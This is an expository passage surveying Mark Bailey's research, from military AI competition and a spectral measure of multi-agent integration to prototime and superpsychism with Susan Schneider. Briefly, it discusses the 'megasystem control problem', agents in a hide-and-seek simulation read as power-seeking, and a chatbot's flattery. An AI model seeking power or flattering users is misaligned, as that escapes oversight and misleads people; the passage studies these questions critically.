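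Bailey's advice to resist competition is harder to follow than his advice to be careful, because a government that believes AI will give it a decisive edge has little reason to stop competing unless others do too. *Peering Inside the Black Box*, from the Australian defense site The Forge, describes states investing in AI because they believe this. The United States has announced billions of dollars of military AI investment, China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and several other states are investing too.

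On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

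The decision fits Bailey's call for cooperation, but it is much narrower than his advice because rules for weapons would not affect most of the competition over AI. Governments could agree on which targets are off limits, for example, without deciding whether people can explain a neural network. They will also face the problem of verification, which Bailey left open in 2023. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could remove a weapon's need for human approval.

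### AI megasystems

The argument so far concerns one AI system at a time, and in another paper on his PhilPeople list, probably from 2025 or 2026, Bailey criticizes AI safety research for the same narrow focus. He argues that alignment researchers usually imagine a single agent with clear boundaries, consistent preferences and an objective that people can read. In practice, companies are building AI into cloud platforms, social media and sensors, where many systems interact with each other and with people. He calls the resulting networks AI megasystems.

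The idea grew out of a collaboration. Bailey and Kilian had already touched on such group failures in 2022, and Schneider and Kilian wrote about megasystems in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, credits that article with naming the "megasystem control problem" and thanks Bailey for helpful conversations. (The journal issue bears the date November 2024, although she finished the paper in January 2025.)

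Schneider points out that a company can correct its own chatbot when it behaves strangely, but no company or government has authority over all the competing systems on the internet. She compares studying a single chatbot to watching one bird to explain a flock. It may even be impossible to tell where a megasystem begins and ends, because one app can belong to several networks at once.

As evidence, Schneider cites an OpenAI simulation of hide-and-seek in which teams of AI agents stockpiled objects to gain an advantage. She sees this as power-seeking, but hoarding objects is a good way to win that game. The simulation better supports a more modest claim, that competing agents can find strategies their designers did not plan.

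The critique of alignment is sound even without the simulation. Suppose two power companies each use an AI agent to keep their own customers supplied. In a cold spell, both agents buy all the reserve power they can get, and the shared grid fails. Each agent did what its owner wanted, so aligning each one with its owner could not have prevented the failure. But a network of badly aligned agents would hardly be safer, so aligning individual agents is still necessary.

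Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, are more hopeful about systems with many agents. They want developers to embrace limits on resources and the distributed nature of real AI use, which Bailey and Schneider see as a source of danger. The danger probably depends largely on how the agents connect and whether anyone can disconnect them when something goes wrong.

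### Measuring whether many agents act as one

Telling a megasystem from a crowd of separate programs requires measuring how closely the parts depend on each other. Bailey and Schneider propose such a measure in *When Wholes Resist Decomposition*, published in *Entropy* on March 28, 2026. They drew on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness based on how far a system resists division into parts. That theory's own measure takes too much computation for all but very small systems. Both authors developed the idea and wrote the text, and Bailey devised the method. The paper gives his department as "AI, Cyber, Influence and Data Science", a name that his biographies do not use.

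Their method starts with a record of what each agent does over time. For every pair of agents $i$ and $j$, it calculates the mutual information $M_{ij}$, which is how much the activity of one tells an observer about the activity of the other. This gives a network whose links have different strengths. The next step is to find a natural place to cut the network in two. For this, Bailey and Schneider use a matrix called the normalized Laplacian,

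$$L = I - D^{-1/2} M D^{-1/2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each agent's total mutual information with the others. The eigenvector of $L$ with the second-smallest eigenvalue assigns each agent a number, and the sign of the number puts the agent in group $A$ or group $B$. The score is the share of all mutual information that crosses the cut:

$$\Phi_{\text{spectral}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A,\, j \in B} M_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} M_{ij}}$$

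In a hypothetical system of four agents, agents 1 and 2 share one unit of information, as do agents 3 and 4, while each of the other four pairs shares 0.1 units. The method cuts the system between the two close pairs. The links across the cut add up to 0.4 out of a total of 2.4, so the score is about 0.17. This low score means that the system splits easily into two parts.

Bailey and Schneider tried the measure on four simulated systems, each run once with 50 agents for 150 time steps. Independent oscillators should have scored near zero but got a moderate score. Each estimate used data from only ten time steps, sorted into three levels, so unrelated signals often looked related by chance. When oscillators gradually fell into step, the score became erratic instead of rising steadily. The clearest result came from a model of neurons that inhibit each other. The score fell as activity settled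 on a few neurons, which is what they would expect as the system becomes simpler.

The worst problem appeared with perfectly synchronized oscillators. When every pair shares the same amount of information, the method gives no basis for choosing one cut over another. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs. A cut into two groups of 25 crosses 625 of them, for a score of 0.51, while a cut that separates one agent from the rest crosses 49 and gives the same system a score of 0.04. The score also depends only on the relative strength of the links, so weak chance correlations and strong real ones can produce the same number.

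A measure based on pairwise links can miss a dependence among three or more agents. Suppose two agents vote yes or no at random, and a third votes yes if they disagree and no if they agree. Any two of the votes look unrelated, so the score is zero, even though the first two votes determine the third. Bailey and Schneider acknowledge that their measure cannot capture this kind of joint dependence, called synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends methods that can detect it.

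Riedl applied such methods to groups of language-model agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. The agents proposed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. With plain instructions, the groups showed synergy over time but little alignment between agents. When Riedl told the agents to think about what the others might do, they also began to complement each other in pursuit of the goal. Groups performed better only when they had both a shared direction and different roles. Bailey and Schneider's simulations, by contrast, include no AI agents.

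They present their measure as a proof of concept. They want to compare it with exact calculations on small systems, repeat the runs, and test whether it responds to interventions in a system. They also stress that the measure is relative to an observer. A high score would mean that a person with this kind of data cannot easily divide the system, not that the system is indivisible in itself. Even a well-tested version could therefore support only a claim of weak inexplainability.

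## Work with Susan Schneider on consciousness and physics

The measure that Bailey and Schneider published in *Entropy* adapts a theory of consciousness. Schneider, a philosopher of mind who directs the Center for the Future Mind at Florida Atlantic University, has studied consciousness for much of her career. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher known for arguing that thinking is a kind of computation, supervised her doctorate, and she later held a chair in astrobiology at NASA and the Library of Congress. In her book *Artificial You*, she asks whether machines could be conscious and whether a person could survive being moved into a computer. She and Bailey have proposed that consciousness belongs to a level of reality beneath space and time.

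### How the collaboration began

Bailey recommended Schneider's *Artificial You* in his Research Short of March 2023, and by May he was a fellow at her center. At his symposium that June, both worried about what AI might do to public knowledge. According to National Intelligence University, Schneider said she had spoken to Congress about "deeper fakes", and Bailey called the loss of the concept of truth a huge national security issue.

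The idea for the physics work came from Schneider. Hunt interviewed her and Bailey together in *The Coming Collision of Consciousness and Technology*, a 2025 podcast, soon after MindFest, a conference held by Schneider's center. Bailey said it was his third MindFest, and the program included a session on *Unknowable Minds*. Schneider recalled that conversations with the physicist Roger Penrose during the pandemic got her thinking about causes that run backward in time. She put an early version of her idea into a paper, then decided that, as a philosopher of mind, she needed a partner in physics. She "knew Mark knew physics", so she called him. She doesn't say how he knew it, and her remark doesn't establish the field of his doctorate.

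Schneider credits Bailey with bringing in quantum Darwinism, an account of how everyday objects emerge from quantum ones. The two had also written an article on AI and knowledge for the magazine *Nautilus*. Hunt was a friendly interviewer, since he and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler have their own theory linking consciousness to resonance. Schneider described the new theory as extending that idea down to the quantum level.

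### Entanglement and prototime

The theory starts from quantum entanglement. Physicists can prepare two photons, particles of light, so that if they meet polarizing filters set at the same angle, either both pass or neither does, however far apart they are. If the filters are 60 degrees apart, the results agree only 25 percent of the time, because quantum mechanics gives the probability of agreement as $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the filters.

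Experiments count against the idea that the photons leave their source with their results already fixed, like a pair of gloves packed in separate boxes. Suppose they carry a fixed result, pass or stop, for filters at each of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. With three angles and only two possible results, at least two of the angles must share a result, so measurements at different angles should agree at least a third of the time. The measured rate is lower, as quantum mechanics predicts. This is a simple version of an argument by the physicist John Bell. Nobody can use entanglement to send a message, because each researcher sees a random run of passes and stops, and the pattern appears only when they compare notes. The standard view is therefore that entanglement is a correlation and that neither photon acts on the other.

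In *The Prototime Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, Schneider and Bailey (2025) find a correlation without a cause bizarre. They assume, for the sake of argument, that there is a cause, and place it outside space so that it doesn't have to travel faster than light. They add a fifth dimension or parameter, prototime, to the three dimensions of space and one of time. Entangled things connect directly in prototime. In the podcast, Bailey compared prototime to a topology, a mathematical structure that describes how things connect without measuring the distance between them. A subway map similarly shows which stations are linked but not how far apart they are.

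Prototime also lacks an arrow, or a difference between past and future. Schneider and Bailey use quantum Darwinism to supply one. When a quantum system interacts with its surroundings, it soon stops behaving like a combination of several states at once, a process called decoherence. Some states, called pointer states, survive this process, and the surroundings acquire many copies of information about them. For example, light bouncing off a chair carries information about its position to everyone in the room, so they agree on where it is. Schneider and Bailey argue that decoherence gives time its direction by adding entropy, or disorder. They cite experiments with photons and with a nitrogen atom in a diamond that fit quantum Darwinism. But those experiments tested how everyday behavior emerges from quantum behavior, and their results would be the same if prototime did not exist.

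The theory is more distinctive in its account of "delayed choice" experiments. Particles that can pass through either of two slits build up a striped pattern on a screen. The stripes vanish if a detector records which slit each particle used, even if researchers decide to switch the detector on after the particle has gone through. Schneider and Bailey argue that prototime has no before and after, so the later choice is already part of what determines the result. The same reasoning gets around the argument about the three filters, which assumes that the photons' responses do not depend on the angles researchers will choose later.

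Their view commits them to determinism. Bailey told Hunt that everything that will ever happen could be mapped out in prototime. He said people could never read the map, so they might still have free will in effect. He and Schneider also allow that the everyday world, including human consciousness, may have no causal power of its own.

Ordinary quantum mechanics already predicts the results of all these experiments, so they cannot favor prototime over its rivals. In a later draft, Schneider and Bailey concede that key claims cannot be tested yet and that the theory needs more mathematics, though they point out that other interpretations of quantum mechanics have similar problems. The missing mathematics matters most for the probabilities, because a deterministic theory should explain why the photons agree 25 percent of the time rather than, say, 20. Schneider and Bailey raise this question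 but answer that nobody has access to the future states needed to work it out.

### What is prototime?

Many physicists who think spacetime emerges from something else think that its source is timeless. Schneider and Bailey reply that a timeless mathematical structure could not produce change, or even a concrete world. They therefore propose that prototime contains properties with causal powers, which by their nature bring things about.

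The philosophers Baron and Eskens (2026), in *What Could Prototime Be?*, compare prototime with different theories of time and conclude that it is simply time. They suggest instead understanding prototime in modal terms, as about what is possible. Their paper appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* as one of Schneider and Bailey's.

This criticism is hard to escape. If events in prototime cause one another, they seem to have an order, and a causal order looks much like time without a direction. Some physicists already think time is fundamentally like that, so the new name would add little. If prototime is instead a catalog of possibilities, it fits the idea that a particle can be in several states at once. But possibilities don't cause anything, and Schneider and Bailey introduced prototime specifically so that causes would have somewhere to act.

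Another paper on Bailey's PhilPeople list describes prototime as an orthomodular lattice of "consistency relations". Such a lattice orders statements about a quantum system by which ones imply which others, and physicists use it because quantum statements break some rules of ordinary logic. This is the sort of mathematics the theory lacked. But consistency concerns which statements could be true together, so this description seems closer to Baron and Eskens's alternative, which involves possibilities, than to a realm of causes.

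### Superpsychism

The hard problem of consciousness is the question of why physical processes come with experience. In an earlier Scientific American article, *Spacetime Emergence, Panpsychism and the Nature of Consciousness*, Schneider argued that emergent spacetime seems to make the problem even harder. Human experience is closely tied to time and space, so it is difficult to see how such experience could arise from ingredients that have neither.

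Schneider and Bailey propose superpsychism, which holds that the basic ingredients of the world are already conscious. It is a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the world rather than something that appears only in complicated brains. They set it out in a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. MPCR Lab confirms in *Schneider and Bailey Publish 'Superpsychism' in Journal of Consciousness Studies* that they wrote it together.

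According to Closer To Truth's *Schneider and Bailey’s Entangled Superpsychism*, Schneider and Bailey hold that everything in spacetime emerges from one immense web of entanglement, the "megaobject". They consider the megaobject the basic conscious thing, whereas cosmopsychists think it is the universe as a whole. They believe the megaobject, which lies beneath the universe of space and time, has a higher form of consciousness than anything in that universe. They add that it would be "premature to conclude" that people are the creations of a cosmic mind.

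Their reasons for calling the megaobject conscious are that it forms a single whole, that its parts are in perfect step, and that its entropy is zero. The entropy here is von Neumann entropy, which measures how uncertain the state of a quantum system is:

$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the probabilities of the distinct states the system might be in. The pair of entangled photons has only one possible state, with probability 1, so its entropy is zero. Each photon alone is equally likely to pass or stop, so its probabilities are ½ and ½ and its entropy is one bit. The state of the pair is therefore completely definite even though each photon is as uncertain as it can be. This is why entanglement appeals to someone looking for a unified mind.

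But zero entropy is cheap. A single electron in a definite state has it too, with no entanglement at all, as a footnote in the later draft of the prototime paper acknowledges. Being in step is not a reliable sign of consciousness either. During some epileptic seizures, huge numbers of neurons fire together while the patient is unconscious. (Quantum coherence is also a different thing from neurons firing in rhythm, so evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the other.)

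Schneider and Bailey also argue that consciousness, like everything else, depends on the fundamental level of physics. Most philosophers would accept that, but it does not show that the megaobject is conscious, just as digestion's dependence on the same level does not show that the megaobject digests. A panpsychist can fairly reply that chemistry fully explains digestion but not consciousness. Superpsychism is then only as strong as the general case for panpsychism, and entanglement adds little to that case.

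Bailey himself raised another difficulty, asking why there are billions of separate minds, each unaware of what the others feel, if one vast consciousness underlies everything. He suggested to Hunt that some undiscovered field might resonate with certain structures, such as brains, and so divide the one consciousness into many. Schneider agreed that a gap remained but was optimistic that the theory was right. She joked that her optimism might be because GPT believed it too, then attributed GPT's agreement to the chatbot's habit of flattery.

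### Brains and Tegmark's objection

The same journal published *The Quantum Darwinist Theory of Consciousness*, a much longer attempt, at 64 pages, to connect the theory with brains. PhilPeople lists it among Bailey's works without naming a co-author, but Schneider presumably wrote it with him, since the subtitle describes it as a reply to critics.

Its main target is an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long a quantum combination of states could last in a brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions pass through its membrane. For the neuron to be firing and not firing at once, all those ions would have to be inside and outside at once. A single collision with a water molecule is enough to end this state for an ion, and such collisions never stop in a warm, wet brain. Tegmark found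 that the combinations last between $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-13}$ seconds, while the brain processes that matter for thinking take between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$ seconds, at least ten billion times longer.

Some defenders of quantum theories disputed his numbers. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* revises the estimates for microtubules, the hollow tubes that help cells keep their shape. Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff locate consciousness in these tubes, and under the revised estimates, quantum states could last long enough to matter. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, disagreed with parts of that reply and found Penrose and Hameroff's model incompatible with decoherence, though they thought a different quantum model of the brain might still be viable.

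Bailey and Schneider reply to critics by giving up on long-lived quantum states. They propose that consciousness arises from stable patterns that form repeatedly across neurons and microtubules, and they argue that certain geometric structures make use of thermal noise. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), an early response to Tegmark, had already given decoherence a constructive role. In the podcast, Schneider had considered it an advantage that the theory needed no particular mechanism in microtubules, so the reply commits them to more biological claims than before.

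The reply gets around Tegmark's calculation, which concerns how long one quantum state lasts, not whether a brain can rebuild a pattern. A wave in a stadium can go around for minutes although each spectator stands for only a second. But explaining a stadium wave doesn't require quantum mechanics, and the same may be true of the brain. In quantum Darwinism, the information about pointer states survives and gets copied, and it behaves classically, while the delicate combinations of states are lost. If a pattern lasts because the brain keeps re-creating it, ordinary neuroscience may be able to describe everything that lasts.

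To answer Tegmark fully, Bailey and Schneider would need an effect in the brain that their theory predicts and a classical model does not. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, cites evidence that inhaled anesthetics act on microtubules. This gives more reason to study microtubules, but an anesthetic could interfere with their ordinary chemistry, so the evidence does not single out a quantum explanation.

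The reply also fits awkwardly with superpsychism, in which perfect coherence makes the megaobject so conscious. On the reply's account, brains become conscious through patterns that survive the loss of coherence. Both could be true if consciousness comes in different forms, but then coherence cannot be the general mark of consciousness. According to the subtitle, the paper offers a metric for what makes something conscious, which would be most useful if it gave clear answers in disputed cases such as AI.

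### Conscious AI

Superpsychism alone does not show whether an AI system is conscious, because computer chips emerge from the same base as brains. Bailey addresses the question more directly in *Is AI Conscious?*, a primer forthcoming in *Philosophy and Mind Sciences*. Its outline on PhilPeople distinguishes intelligence, roughly the ability to solve problems, from consciousness, which is having experiences. A chess program, for example, is intelligent in this sense but doesn't show any sign of consciousness. The outline also treats sentience separately. Many people use that word for the ability to feel pleasure or pain, which matters morally because a being that can suffer can be wronged.

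The primer assesses AI systems case by case, so a verdict on chatbots need not apply to every machine. Schneider does the same in the podcast, where she is "very skeptical" that large language models are conscious but would take the possibility seriously in a system that included organoids, small clusters of living brain tissue. She has designed tests that question a machine about ideas such as the soul, which should be hard for it to grasp without experiences of its own. The tests work only on a system that has never had access to human writing about consciousness. Today's chatbots were trained on a great deal of it, so their claims to have feelings may just repeat what people say.

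Closer To Truth has also interviewed Bailey alone, in videos posted without transcripts, on what conscious AI might do and on morality in the age of AI. In the podcast with Hunt, Bailey said he uses GPT for ideas, phrasing and finding sources, and considers this safe if the user knows enough to spot nonsense. But he placed himself near the "doomer camp" and objected to giving AI control where a failure could be disastrous, especially in life-or-death decisions.

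None of this depends on whether AI is conscious, since a machine with no experiences could be just as unpredictable. Bailey thought that only a global agreement could keep AI out of such decisions, and he doubted there would be one. The least bad alternative he could think of was mutual deterrence, as in the Cold War. This is in tension with his own argument, because deterrence works only if each side can predict how the other's weapons will respond, and he believes AI weapons may surprise even their owners.

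His PhilPeople page also lists a paper that uses Kant's aesthetics to defend a weak form of transhumanism, the movement to improve people through technology. The paper treats fragility and finitude as necessary for beauty and meaning, so it rejects the stronger aim of freeing people from human limits altogether.
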